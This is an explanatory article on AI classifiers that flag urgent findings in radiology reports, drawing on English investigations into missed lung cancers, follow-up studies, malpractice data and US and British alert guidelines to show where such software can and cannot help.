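# AI triage of radiology reports for urgent communication: what it catches, what it misses and where patients are harmed

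## How does an urgent finding get from the radiologist to the doctor who must act?

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, describes what a scan shows in a radiology report. The report goes to the referring clinician, the doctor or other professional who ordered the scan and has to act on the result. Most reports can wait in an electronic inbox until the clinician gets to them, but a few are urgent. A bleed in the brain needs treatment within minutes or hours, and someone needs to notice an unexpected possible tumour within days. In these cases the radiologist should also contact the clinician, usually by phone or electronic alert.

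AI triage of radiology reports uses a report classifier, software that analyses the text of each report and flags those that appear to contain an urgent finding. Some classifiers match a fixed list of words. Others learn from reports that radiologists have labelled, and newer ones use large language models (LLMs), general text models that a user can instruct in ordinary words. How useful a flag is depends a good deal on the steps before and after it.

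### From the order to the finished report

Suppose a man of 62 falls off a ladder and an emergency doctor orders a CT scan of his chest to look for broken ribs. This example follows the usual steps. The American College of Radiology, the main professional body of US radiologists, asks the doctor to include the relevant symptoms with the order and, if possible, a specific question for the radiologist to answer (*ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025). In Britain, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges also asks for a contact detail that works out of hours, since somebody may need to ring it (*Alerts and notification of imaging reports*, 2022).

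Staff check that the scan suits the clinical question, choose the settings and take the man's images. If they suspect a critical finding, one that could kill or seriously harm him unless someone acts within minutes or hours, they alert a clinician while the man is still in the department. Otherwise the images go to the hospital's archive and the scan joins a worklist, the queue of scans awaiting a radiologist. Departments often work through that queue in order of arrival, regardless of urgency, according to *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a 2026 hospital study.

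Radiologists usually report emergency scans soonest, but there is often still a delay, and other people act during it. England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch notes in *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* that the emergency doctor will often look at the images first and may miss something subtle. By the time the radiologist's report arrives, the patient may be on another ward or at home.

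The radiologist opens the images, compares them with any earlier ones and dictates a report, which voice recognition software turns into text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting as still mostly manual dictation, but software now writes some of the text. *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Hardner, 2026) describes a commercial product that drafts the radiologist's conclusions from the dictated findings. A trainee's report may go out as provisional before a supervisor's second reading, and a radiologist can later attach an addendum that changes the conclusion.

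In *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), the Royal College of Radiologists recommends that British hospitals call a report "completed" when its last author signs off. Hospitals now use several terms for this. The College also cautions against treating the time to a completed report as the time until someone reads it and acts.

### What a report contains

Report layouts differ, but a common one has four parts. The indication gives the reason for the scan, here "fall from ladder, rib fracture?". The clinical history gives the background, such as a past cancer or a long smoking habit. Under findings, the radiologist goes through the body region by region and lists both normal and abnormal results: no rib fracture, heart of normal size, a 2 cm nodule in the right lung. The impression comes last, summarizing the radiologist's conclusions and sometimes recommending a next step. For this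 man, the radiologist might write one line ruling out a fracture and another describing a nodule suspicious for cancer, with advice to refer him to a lung specialist. The nodule is an incidental finding, meaning it is unrelated to the reason for the scan.

*All About Your Radiology Report*, a patient guide on RadiologyInfo.org, calls the impression the most important part of the report, and many clinicians seem to concentrate on it. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, cite one survey in which only 55.7% of clinicians read the whole report thoroughly, and another in which more than 40% read only the conclusions, or read only those in detail. According to *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* (2026), emergency department clinicians use the wording of the impression to judge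 how soon a surgeon should see the patient. Clinicians can therefore easily overlook a nodule that the radiologist describes under findings but leaves out of the impression.

Software can also miss a finding that the radiologist leaves out of the impression. *Automatic detection of actionable findings and communication mentions in radiology reports* describes a classifier, built by a Dutch hospital team, that takes the impression as its input. It uses the findings section only when a report has no impression, as was the case for 27.5% of the 1,000 reports in the team's test. If the radiologist filled in the impression but mentioned a nodule only under findings, the nodule would not be in the classifier's input.

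### Routine filing and nonroutine communication

In routine communication, the completed report goes through the hospital's usual channel into the electronic record, where the referring clinician opens it. The radiologist must deliver the report, and the American College of Radiology holds the referring clinician jointly responsible for obtaining the results of the scans they order and acting on them.

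Nonroutine communication is a phone call, message or alert from the radiologist in addition to the filed report. The American guidance suggests it for findings that need immediate or urgent treatment, for a final reading that contradicts an earlier one in a way that could harm the patient, and for significant unexpected findings that may get worse if nobody acts, such as the man's nodule. Radiologists call a finding actionable if it needs this extra communication, whether within minutes, hours or days.

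A conversation by phone or in person is the most reliable method. The College also accepts electronic messages, provided the system records that the message arrived and that the recipient acknowledged it. Either way, the radiologist should document the communication, for example by noting in the report the date, time, method and name of the person who took the message. This note is often the only record of the call that software can later find.

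In Britain, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges recommends that radiologists insert a code word such as CRITICAL or CANCER into the report. When the report is complete, the system sends the referring clinician a digital alert, which the clinician must acknowledge. If the patient needs immediate intervention, someone also phones. The Academy wants each hospital to have a way of chasing alerts that nobody has acted on, and proposes a Results Coordination Team of hospital staff who phone clinicians about critical reports and follow up neglected alerts, typically after 48 hours. One system already in use in Britain emails a reminder every 24 hours and notifies the head of the clinical service after 96 hours without a response.

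In closed-loop communication, a result counts as communicated only when the recipient has acknowledged it. This is an improvement on sending a message without asking for confirmation. HSIB found that opening a report, which generates an automatic read receipt, is an unreliable sign that anyone has taken it in. A separate, deliberate acknowledgement is better, but it does not guarantee that the clinician acted on the result.

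The alert may also reach the wrong person. It normally goes to whoever ordered the scan, but the emergency doctor may have handed the man over hours ago. Under the British guidance, that doctor is then responsible for redirecting the alert. HSIB considered critical findings less likely to be lost, because they usually prompt a phone call. It worried more about findings like the nodule, which seldom lead to a direct conversation and reach a clinical team focused on another problem, in this case the man's ribs.

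An urgent finding sometimes reaches the doctor through the patient. Many patients can open their reports online immediately, and some read them before the clinician does. The Academy would prefer the system to hold back reports carrying an alert until the referring clinician has reviewed them or an agreed time has passed. The American College accepts that a radiologist who cannot reach the clinician quickly may tell the patient directly.

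### Where a report classifier fits

Nearly all of this communication depends on the radiologist deciding, while working through a long list of scans, that a finding deserves a call or a code word. The multicentre study *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports* justifies automating this step on the grounds that existing notification systems add to radiologists' work and rely on their subjective judgement of what is actionable.

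A report classifier analyzes the text of the radiologist's report, so it cannot flag a nodule that the radiologist missed or did not mention. It can only catch failures to communicate findings that are already in the report.

Image triage is a different product that works earlier, on the images themselves. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the US regulator's register of device types, defines it as software that analyses medical images to prioritise time-sensitive cases for review. Its benefit is that a radiologist reads the scan sooner. A review of 38 studies, cited by Yi and colleagues, found that reordering the worklist cut the time to a report by 43.7%. That figure doesn't indicate what a report classifier might achieve, because a report classifier can't start until the radiologist has dictated.

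Hospitals can put a report classifier to three uses: prompting the radiologist, alerting someone else, or auditing past reports.

The software flags a finding, such as a nodule, when the radiologist is about to sign the report, and the radiologist either calls the doctor or dismisses the prompt. A mistaken flag does the least harm at this point, because the radiologist has the images open and can judge it in seconds. But the prompt still interrupts the radiologist, and it leaves the decision with the same person who might otherwise not have passed the finding on.

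After the radiologist signs the report, an alert goes to the referring clinician or to a safety team. Chi Mei Hospital in Taiwan already uses a mild version of this, described by Weng and colleagues. When a clinician opens a report, the computer system colours important words such as "nodule", as it does abnormal blood counts. Software can compare a blood count with a normal range, but a report is free text, in which "no nodule" contains the same keyword as "nodule". Weng and colleagues warn that a system that can't tell these apart will produce so many false alarms that clinicians start to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Sending the alerts to a safety team first would spare clinicians some of the false alarms, but people would have to be paid to check them.

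An audit searches filed reports for actionable findings with no recorded communication. The Dutch team built two classifiers for this, one to detect the finding and one to detect a phrase showing that the radiologist had told somebody. A human reviewer then checks the reports that have the finding but not the phrase. Radiologists who read the team's random sample of 1,000 reports marked 325 as containing an actionable finding and found a mention of communication in only 44. The gap probably overstates the failures, since a radiologist may have phoned without noting the call in the report, but it gives a rough idea of how many reports would need checking.

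Manual audits are slow and tend to be narrower. A Royal College of Radiologists template for auditing alerts sets aside 10 hours for a radiologist or clinician to review cases, starting from a list of patients for whom an alert went out. This shows whether anyone responded to the alerts, but it can't find patients for whom nobody raised one. Software that can process every report has an advantage in finding those patients. A monthly audit comes far too late to help a patient with a bleed in the brain, though it may still be in time for one with a lung nodule.

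### Counting right and wrong flags

A true positive is a report that the classifier correctly flags as needing urgent communication, and a false positive is one that it flags by mistake. A false negative is a report that needs urgent communication but is not flagged, and a true negative is one that does not need it and is not flagged. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 reports.

| | Needs urgent communication | Does not need it | Total |
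|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts.

- Prevalence is the share of all reports that need urgent communication: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of reports needing urgent communication that the software flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
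- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged reports that really need urgent communication: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Specificity is the share of reports not needing urgent communication that the software leaves unflagged: 890 of 950, or about 94%.

Recall matters most to the patient with the nodule, while precision matters most to the person who has to answer the flags. Here, six in every ten flags would be false alarms.

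Raising recall usually lowers precision. Many classifiers give each report a probability and flag those above a cut-off that the hospital chooses. If the hospital in this example lowered the cut-off, the software might flag 47 of the 50 urgent reports, along with 200 ordinary ones. Recall would rise to 94% and precision would drop to 19%.

The columns of the table come from people who read the reports and decide which ones needed urgent communication. Their labels are the reference standard, which researchers use to score the software. In the Dutch study, two radiologists labelled every report separately and then resolved their differences together. They had disagreed about whether a report contained an actionable finding in 132 of the 1,000 test reports.

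## How are patients harmed when a reported finding is not communicated or acted on?

Patients are usually harmed by delay. A radiologist reports a possible cancer, nobody follows it up, and by the time another doctor finds it, the cancer may have spread. Two deaths in England show how this happens, even where the hospital has a procedure for passing on such findings.

### A chest X-ray in July 2017

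HSIB's investigation, published in July 2019, centres on a 76-year-old woman who woke early on Saturday 15 July 2017 with chest pain and shortness of breath. An ambulance took her to an emergency department, where she had a chest X-ray at 10:18. Other tests pointed to a heart attack. At 13:50 a junior doctor looked at the X-ray and wrote "lung fields clear" in the patient's notes, but the image showed a possible mass low in the right lung, behind the diaphragm. Two senior doctors who later looked at it were not surprised that a non-specialist had missed the mass.

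The woman spent five days on a cardiology ward, moved to a neighbouring hospital for a procedure to widen a blocked artery, and went home on 21 July. The discharge summary for her GP did not mention the X-ray, which no radiologist had yet reported. A change of computer system had left the radiology department with a backlog, and her report took 12 days.

On 27 July a radiologist described a 45 mm opacity that "may represent a right lung base mass". The report did not contain the word "cancer" or recommend a next step, but the radiologist recognised that the finding mattered and asked the office staff to return the report to the emergency department. They printed it and carried it over, and a receptionist signed for it. The next day an emergency consultant read it, worked out that the woman had been a cardiology patient, and emailed her consultant cardiologist. The emergency consultant also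 wrote the cardiologist a letter, with a copy for the GP.

Neither the cardiologist nor the GP got the letter, and HSIB could not establish whether anyone had printed it. The cardiologist opened the email but does not remember reading it. He had just returned from three weeks' leave to hundreds of messages, was receiving another 50 to 100 a day, and was on call for emergencies that week. The hospital did not require him to acknowledge the result, so nobody noticed that he hadn't acted on it.

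Twelve weeks later, on 20 October, the woman went to her GP with a cough, breathlessness and chest pain. The GP looked up her hospital results, found the July report and ordered another X-ray the same day. The mass was slightly larger, and there was now a possible second one in the other lung. A lung specialist saw her on 6 November. Three days later she went into hospital, struggling to breathe, and a CT scan on 10 November showed cancer in both lungs. Doctors told her they could only offer palliative treatment, which eases symptoms without curing the disease. She died at home on 31 January 2018.

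Even without the delay, she might not have been cured. The hospital's own investigators thought she would probably not have been fit enough for curative treatment in July, because she had lung disease and had recently had a heart attack. Earlier palliative treatment might have made her more comfortable or modestly lengthened her life. Her husband spoke to HSIB about the time together they had lost.

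A report classifier would probably have made little difference in this case. The radiologist had already identified the finding, and an emergency department consultant had read the report within a day, but the process failed at the next handover.

### A CT scan in late 2020

In the second case, the radiologist and the surgeon had different ideas about who would raise the alarm. Alison Hewitt (2023), senior coroner for the City of London, described the case in *Peter Harris*, one of the reports English coroners write when they believe a hospital could prevent future deaths.

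In October 2020 a colorectal surgeon at Queen's Hospital in Romford ordered a CT scan of Harris's chest, abdomen and pelvis because Harris had lost a lot of weight. The radiologist's report, dated 8 November, described several lung nodules and listed cancer that had spread to the lungs as a possible cause. Neither the surgeon nor Harris's GP ever saw the report. The radiologist had not sent an alert because the request form said the scan was to rule out cancer, so suspected cancer did not count as an incidental finding. The surgeon believed the system would alert him to any suspected cancer. Someone might have noticed the report at one of Harris's three outpatient appointments, but the hospital cancelled all of them.

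Harris had another chest CT in April 2022. Staff used a second hospital number for him, and the report took more than six weeks. Before the report was ready, he was admitted to hospital with fluid around his heart, and doctors diagnosed stage 4 lung cancer, meaning it had already spread. He died on 10 June 2022, aged 73.

Hewitt concluded that if the surgical team had seen the 2020 report, they would probably have arranged yearly checks, which might have caught the tumour sooner. But the tumour had probably grown quickly, and yearly checks might have missed it. She could not say whether monitoring would have prevented his death.

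She was also worried about the hospital trust's response. Its new policy covered only unexpected cancers, and by the radiologist's reasoning this one had been expected, so the same thing could happen again. The trust was also introducing an electronic read receipt, but doctors could choose whether to use it, which would make unread reports harder to find.

A classifier trained on the reports that radiologists chose to flag may learn not to flag reports like Harris's. One that flagged every suspicion of cancer might have caught Harris's report, but it would also flag many reports that clinicians are already waiting for.

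### Where findings get lost

HSIB described the route from report to treatment as a series of steps, each of which can go wrong. A finding can be lost at six points.

The radiologist may miss the finding. In Judiciary UK's *Matthew Goldsmith* (2025), a coroner reported that three radiologists had missed findings in the same patient's case. The trust, which had also treated Harris, had no system of peer review, in which radiologists check a sample of each other's work. The Royal College of Radiologists expects hospitals to check 5 to 10% of cases this way.

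Sometimes a radiologist reports a finding but does nothing to draw attention to it. *The role of radiology in diagnostic error* (Siegal, Stratchko and DeRoo, 2017) describes a patient who was scanned for rib pain. The ribs were fine, but the radiologist noticed a small lung nodule and recommended follow-up. The radiologist did not tick the "abnormal result" box, so the patient's primary care doctor never learned of the nodule. Three years later the patient had lung cancer with a poor prognosis.

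The same kind of failure can kill much faster. In another of their cases, a trainee saw only mild swelling on a neck X-ray. A second reader realised the airway might close and wrote this down, but did not phone anyone. The patient came back to the emergency department in respiratory arrest and died.

Diagnostic Imaging reported a survey of American College of Radiology members in which 97% said they would call the referring clinician about emergency findings, but only 24% said they would call about unexpected significant ones.

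A message can also go astray, as the letters did in the HSIB case. InquestIQ's *Khadija Kerri* reproduces a coroner's account of a similar problem at Doncaster Royal Infirmary. An outside company that reported scans for the hospital realised within 24 hours that it had missed some fractures, and told the hospital. The hospital had no clear procedure for getting a corrected report to the team treating the patient, and her care was delayed. This problem becomes more likely the more often a patient moves. HSIB found that if a patient has moved between two specialties, the emergency department may send the result to the first, which forwards it to the second, which then has to contact the CT booking staff and the lung specialists. Hospital records do not always show who is currently looking after the patient.

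Even when the report arrives, there may be nothing to prompt the clinician to open it. *レポート見落とし事例集* ("Collected cases of overlooked reports"), a Japanese casebook of simplified real events, describes a doctor who ordered a CT scan to check a bulge in a patient's aorta, looked at the images the same day, and told the patient to come back in a year. Three days later, a radiologist filed a report that raised suspicion of kidney cancer. The doctor already had the answer about the aorta and had no reason to return to the scan. The report was discovered a year later, after an ultrasound at a routine health check had also suggested kidney cancer. Kyoto University Hospital's newsletter for risk managers, *リスクマネージャー・メールマガジン* (2025), suggests booking the results appointment for at least two days after the scan.

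In some departments nobody has the job of reading late reports. Judiciary UK's *David Marriott* concerns a patient at Nottingham University Hospitals whose radiologist recommended a repeat chest X-ray in case an infection was hiding something more serious. The coroner found that nobody reviewed reports that arrived after a patient had left the emergency department. HSIB learned on a visit to Nottingham for its own investigation that the emergency department there did not review findings without an alert. A consultant told HSIB that some reports without alerts had turned out to need follow-up, which patients would not have received under the old system. In such a department, a missing alert can mean that nobody reads the report.

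The Kyoto newsletter warns that a doctor can open a report, press the "read" button and still overlook a lesion because they are concentrating on the question that prompted the scan.

Finally, the patient may not know there is anything to ask about. The woman in the HSIB case did not know her July X-ray was abnormal until her GP told her in October. HSIB reviewed English treatment delays from 2017 and counted 27 incidents in which telling the patient about the finding could have prevented serious harm.

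The table shows where a report classifier might help.

| Where the finding gets lost | Example | Could a report classifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist misses it on the image | Goldsmith | No. The report contains nothing to flag. |
| The radiologist reports it but does not escalate it | Harris, the patient with rib pain | Yes. This is where it could help most directly, by prompting the radiologist or alerting someone else. |
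| The message does not reach the right person | The letters in the HSIB case, Kerri | Only if the flag takes a different route, for example to a safety team that finds out who is treating the patient. |
| Nobody reads the report | Marriott, the patient with kidney cancer | Possibly. It could pick out the unread reports that staff should chase first. |
| Someone reads it but does not act | The cardiologist's email | Possibly. Staff could check flagged reports for a later scan or appointment. |
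| Nobody tells the patient | The woman in the HSIB case | Only if the flag also leads to a call or message to the patient. |

### How often does this happen?

Cases like these are good evidence of how a finding gets lost, but not of how often, because investigators only look into cases where something has already gone wrong. Incident reports can be counted, but they exist only if staff notice the failure and report it. A malpractice claim is made only if a patient or relative learns about the error and thinks the harm is serious enough to sue. All three sources leave out patients whose overlooked nodule turned out to be harmless, and probably many who died without anyone looking back at an old report.

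English hospitals reported 41 serious incidents between April 2017 and mid-May 2018 in which a lung cancer diagnosis came late because nobody had acted on a radiology finding. In 13 of them, the emergency department had ordered the scan. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) found the incidents by searching a national database for the word "lung", so the count leaves out other cancers. The NHS in England carries out more than 42 million imaging examinations a year, but nobody knows how many showed a possible lung cancer or how many failures went unreported, so the count can't be turned into a useful rate.

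A Japanese national safety notice from August 2025, *「既読」の画像診断報告書の重要所見への未対応*, gives an even narrower count. It describes a fault in how some hospitals track unread reports. When any doctor opens a report, the system marks it as "read" on the list belonging to the patient's own doctor, who then assumes there is nothing left to look at. Hospitals reported three such cases between January 2021 and June 2025. This count covers only one fault, so the total number of overlooked reports must be higher. *放射線レポート見落とし防止対策* (Hara, 2025) says that accidents involving overlooked reports led Japan to introduce a payment in 2022 for hospitals that have a system for managing them.

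Legal claims have produced larger numbers. *Failure to notify reportable test results* (Gale, Bissett-Siegel and colleagues, 2011) found that communication failures played a role in 4% of cases and 7% of costs between 2004 and 2008. The study was about test results in general and used claims recorded by one insurer, CRICO. It is the source of the often-cited figure that communication failures account for 7% of US malpractice payments, but it does not show this for all US payments or for payments by radiologists.

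Another common claim is that failure to communicate is the second most frequent reason for suing a radiologist. HSIB repeats it, citing a 2010 article by the American radiologist Leonard Berlin. Berlin (2007) had already called failure to communicate "a close second" to failure to diagnose. His numbers are hard to reconcile. He cited a survey in which 25% of US radiologists had faced at least one such lawsuit between 1999 and 2003, but he also put the number of these lawsuits at nine a year. HSIB gives a similar survey figure of 23% for 2013, which radRounds, a radiologists' network, describes as unpublished data from members of the American College of Radiology.

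A much larger dataset points the other way. Whang and colleagues, in *The causes of medical malpractice suits against radiologists in the United States* (2013), used the claims histories that 8,401 radiologists had to submit when they joined a scanning network. They could identify the main allegation in 4,043 cases. Diagnostic errors were the most common, with 14.83 claims per 1,000 years of radiologists' work, followed by complications of procedures with 1.76 and communication with 1.11, of which 0.71 concerned the referring clinician and 0.40 the patient. Health Imaging's *Myth busted* reported that Whang and colleagues remarked on the gap between their data and the widespread belief that communication errors are a common cause of lawsuits.

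Much of the remaining disagreement arises because researchers count different things. Yee's *No need to panic* describes a study by Harvey and colleagues of 879 US radiology claims that closed between 2008 and 2012. Communication was the main allegation in 1.3%. Siegal and colleagues used the same national database for 1,325 claims from 2010 to 2014 and found a communication failure in 23%. They counted any such failure that contributed to the harm, even when the patient had sued over something else, such as a late diagnosis. Their category also includes inadequate consent before a procedure, so some of the 23% has nothing to do with results. English data fall in between. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, coded 24 of 662 radiology claims over two years (3.6%) as a failure to act on abnormal results.

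The claims are more useful for showing which findings get lost. MedPro, a US insurer, found that lung cancer was the most common cancer in its claims about uncommunicated test results. Outside doctors' offices, the usual cause was that nobody had passed on an incidental finding from a scan done in an emergency department or during a hospital stay. Both English patients also had lung cancer, but HSIB had chosen to focus on that disease.

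### Following every alert at one hospital

A better way to measure frequency is to start with every abnormal report and see what happens to the patient. Singh, Thomas and colleagues did this at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008, and reported the results in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*. When a radiologist coded a scan as abnormal and needing action, the system sent an electronic alert to the clinician who had ordered the scan. The alert stayed on the clinician's screen for two weeks or until someone opened it.

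The clinics carried out 123,638 outpatient imaging studies, and 1,196 of them (just under 1%) produced an alert. After two weeks, 217 alerts (18.1%) were still unopened. Similarly, the doctor in charge of clinical information systems at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge told HSIB that an estimated 20% of reports with alerts went unacknowledged. A patient whose alert went unopened may still have received care, since a clinician could have read the report itself or had a call from the radiologist.

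Singh and colleagues therefore checked the medical records as well. If they found no response to a result, they phoned the clinician to ask whether there had been one. Four weeks after the alert, 92 patients' results still had no follow-up, which was 7.7% of alerts and about one in every 1,300 scans.

Opening the alert made little difference to whether follow-up happened. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Someone had opened the alert in 71 of the 92 failures. An earlier study by Singh's group put the failure rate at about 4%, but it covered only unopened alerts.

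When the system alerted both the person who had ordered the scan and the patient's primary care doctor, the odds of missed follow-up were about twice as high as when it alerted only one person. Singh and colleagues suspected that each assumed the other would deal with the result, and seven of the clinicians they phoned said it was someone else's responsibility. But the system sent two alerts when a trainee, specialist or stand-in had ordered the scan, and some of those patients may have been easier to lose track of anyway.

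Phone calls were associated with far fewer lapses in follow-up. Among patients who were not subsequently admitted to hospital, follow-up was missing in 3 of 206 cases (1.5%) where the radiologist had also spoken to a clinician, compared with 84 of 745 (11.3%) where there was only an electronic alert. Calls about lung nodules might not work as well, because radiologists at the hospital were only required to call about life-threatening or emergency findings, which clinicians would probably act on quickly anyway.

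Of the 92 results without follow-up, 62 involved a suspected new cancer, and half were abnormal chest X-rays. Nine months after the scans, 26 of the patients had a new diagnosis, which was cancer in 11 of them. The researchers' phone calls alerted the clinicians to the missed results, and a week later half of the 92 had received appropriate follow-up. The study therefore can't show how much harm these patients would have suffered without the calls.

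The data are old and come from a single hospital system, but the problem persists. AHRQ PSNet's *Why test results are still getting "lost" to follow-up* (2021) summarises interviews with staff at veterans' hospitals across the US, who still mentioned poor tracking systems and having no process for incidental findings.

The 7.7% is also a poor guide to how many patients a report classifier could help. Singh and colleagues started from the alerts, so they did not count abnormal reports that a radiologist had forgotten to code, which are the ones a classifier is best placed to catch. For nearly all of the 92 patients in the study, the radiologist had already done what a classifier would have prompted, and still no one acted on the result.

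## Which findings count as urgent, and who decides?

Professional bodies in the United States and Britain publish lists of urgent findings, but hospitals may change the lists and radiologists may use their own judgement. Researchers who build a report classifier have to decide again which findings count as urgent when they label reports for it, and their decisions differ from one hospital to the next.

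### Minutes, hours or days

The Dutch team took its definition of an actionable finding from a work group of the American College of Radiology. The group's paper, *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (2014), sorts these findings into three categories by whether the clinician needs to know within minutes, hours or days. *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports* (Visser, de Vries and Kors, 2020) describes how two radiologists in Rotterdam applied the scheme. The table combines examples from that paper with some from NORCAL Group, a US malpractice insurer.

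| Category | Communicate within | Examples | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minutes | Bleeding inside the skull; a twisted testicle | Direct conversation |
| 2 | Hours | Pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall); appendicitis; pneumonia; a bone lesion likely to cause a fracture | Conversation, or another method the hospital has agreed |
| 3 | Days | Probable cancer that poses no immediate danger; cirrhosis; a badly narrowed artery without acute symptoms | Electronic message, with confirmation that the clinician received it and understood its importance |

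Categories 1 and 2 are for findings that mean the patient needs treatment soon. Category 3 is for incidental or unexpected findings, such as the lung nodule in the man who fell off a ladder. Whether a finding belongs in category 3 depends partly on what the clinician already suspects, which the report doesn't always make clear.

A finding must also be new or significantly worse than before. The radiologist may not need to call again about a stable tumour that the clinician already knows about, however serious it is.

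The work group did not think anyone could write a definitive list. It offered lists that would suit most general hospitals and told radiologists to treat similarly important findings the same way. In Rotterdam, one radiologist put pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in category 2 although it was not on the list, and the other later agreed.

### What the rules require today

The American College of Radiology calls its practice parameter, last revised in 2025, an educational tool. It does not oblige radiologists to follow the parameter and warns against using it as a legal standard of care. The College says the situations described earlier "may warrant" nonroutine communication. A finding that is not immediately dangerous qualifies if the radiologist reasonably believes it is significant and unexpected. The College says a written departmental policy can be useful but does not require one.

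The American College of Radiology listed the same situations in 2020. Its 2014 version, as quoted by NORCAL Group, differed by including findings that might be "seriously adverse to the patient's health" and could worsen if nobody acted, whether or not anyone expected them. Under the present wording, a radiologist could reasonably decide that a cancer the clinician already suspects, as in Peter Harris's case, doesn't qualify. The College has also issued recommendations on incidental findings in emergency departments, which it describes as best practices, not standards (American College of Radiology, 2023).

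The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires each hospital to put in writing what it counts as a critical result, who reports it to whom, and how long that may take (*National Performance Goals*, 2025). The hospital must also check how promptly its staff report these results. The rule does not require hospitals to count lung nodules as critical results.

These goals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals on 1 January 2026, and the rule on critical results changed from NPSG.02.03.01 to NPG.01.02.01. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the new chapter introduced no new requirements. The Joint Commission told AuntMinnie, for *Joint Commission imaging requirements start soon*, that the chapter groups requirements that go beyond regulation into measurable topics. Hospitals therefore still seem to decide which radiology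 findings are urgent.

In Britain, the main guidance is the 2022 document from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. An adviser from the Royal College of Radiologists led the working party, according to the college's *Recommendations on alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022). NHS England has since issued guidance on releasing reports to patients, but this does not replace the 2022 recommendations, according to the Society of Radiographers' *NHSE release joint guidance with SoR and RCR on digital imaging reports*.

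The Academy wants an alert in three situations, each with its own code word. CANCER is for a new cancer or a newly detected recurrence, including a suspected one. CRITICAL is for findings that could cause immediate or acute harm, such as a bowel perforation or a torn aorta. ADDITION is for an addendum that could change the patient's treatment, which need not be bad news. In one of the Academy's examples, a radiologist first suspects some tumour remains in a patient's liver, then corrects the report to say it is only a collection of blood.

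The Academy asks for a CANCER alert even when the clinician expects the diagnosis, because people may disagree about what was expected. This would have covered Harris's scan. It is also the clearest difference from the American approach.

| Finding | American work group | British guidance |
|---|---|---|
| New bleed in the brain | Within minutes | CRITICAL alert |
| Pneumothorax that is not under tension (not building up pressure in the chest) | Within hours | Not on the list of critical findings |
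| Cirrhosis found by chance | Within days | No national alert |
| Known cancer that has grown | Counts if it is significantly worse | No CANCER alert |
| New cancer that the clinician already suspected | Unclear, because category 3 is for incidental or unexpected findings | CANCER alert |

British hospitals may adapt the critical list and add alerts. The national list includes an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, only if it has ruptured or seems about to, so hospitals have to decide what to do about other aneurysms. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Policy for the Communication of Critical or Urgent Radiology Reports* (2024) records that the trust changed its aneurysm threshold in February 2024, with its vascular team involved. A patient whose aneurysm lay between the old and new thresholds would have needed an urgent communication under only one version of the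 policy.

### Are missing guidelines to blame for delays?

Developers sometimes justify report classifiers by pointing to a lack of guidelines. In *Self-Supervised Contextual Language Representation of Radiology Reports*, Meng, Ganoe and colleagues (2019) call the lack of clear guidelines on which findings need prompt communication one of the main reasons for delay. They built their classifier at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire. Their only source for the claim is a three-page reference by Kitch, Ferris and Campbell in a 2008 summary of patient safety research. They cite the same pages for two other explanations, high workload and a lack of administrative support.

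Guidelines already existed in 2008. The American College of Radiology had adopted its practice parameter in 1991, and England's National Patient Safety Agency had told hospitals in 2007 to set up safety nets for critical and unexpected findings. The American work group's lists appeared in 2014, five years before Meng and colleagues repeated the claim.

The guidelines were arguably vague. HSIB found in 2019 that neither the Patient Safety Agency nor the Royal College of Radiologists had defined exactly which findings were critical, urgent or "unexpected significant". The Royal College left this to the radiologist's judgement and to agreement with local clinical teams. HSIB's advisers said that cautious radiologists issued alerts where others would not, some for fear of being sued.

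Hospitals also used the guidelines inconsistently. A company that reported scans for more than 100 NHS hospitals counted over 100 different codes for directing reports to particular teams or clinics. An adviser told HSIB that a radiologist working remotely for ten hospital trusts might have to learn ten alert systems.

Enforcement was the weakest point. In 2015 the Royal College of Radiologists surveyed British radiology departments, and 154 of 229 replied. Of those, 136 (88%) had a policy for communicating critical, urgent and unexpected findings, but only 26 (17%) had an electronic system for clinicians to acknowledge results, and only 11 had someone regularly monitoring it. HSIB also found that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, did not check whether anyone monitored acknowledgements. The American College of Radiology's *Communication of Actionable Information*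 likewise describes many departments as unable or unwilling to run closed-loop communication and audit it, even where they have a policy.

In HSIB's review of serious incidents, problems with what was notified, and to whom, accounted for 20% of the delays. Confusion over who should follow up accounted for 18%, and the remaining 62% involved other breakdowns, such as a clinician not reviewing the result or nobody planning follow-up. Unclear definitions could therefore explain at most a fifth of the delays, and probably fewer. These figures are only a rough guide, and like other counts of reported incidents, the review may miss many findings for which nobody raised an alert.

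Unclear definitions can do harm, as Harris's case shows, but the evidence does not support calling them a main cause of delay.

### How England tried to fix the definitions

In its first recommendation, made in July 2019, HSIB asked the Royal College of Radiologists to work with other professions on principles for classifying findings, a simpler set of alert codes, and a list of conditions that should always trigger an alert where feasible.

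Some of HSIB's advisers thought the list would have limited value because nobody could write down every scenario or threshold. Others thought it would make alerts more consistent, help clinicians know what to expect and give auditors something to measure against. One adviser pointed out that software could use the list to prompt radiologists to add an alert.

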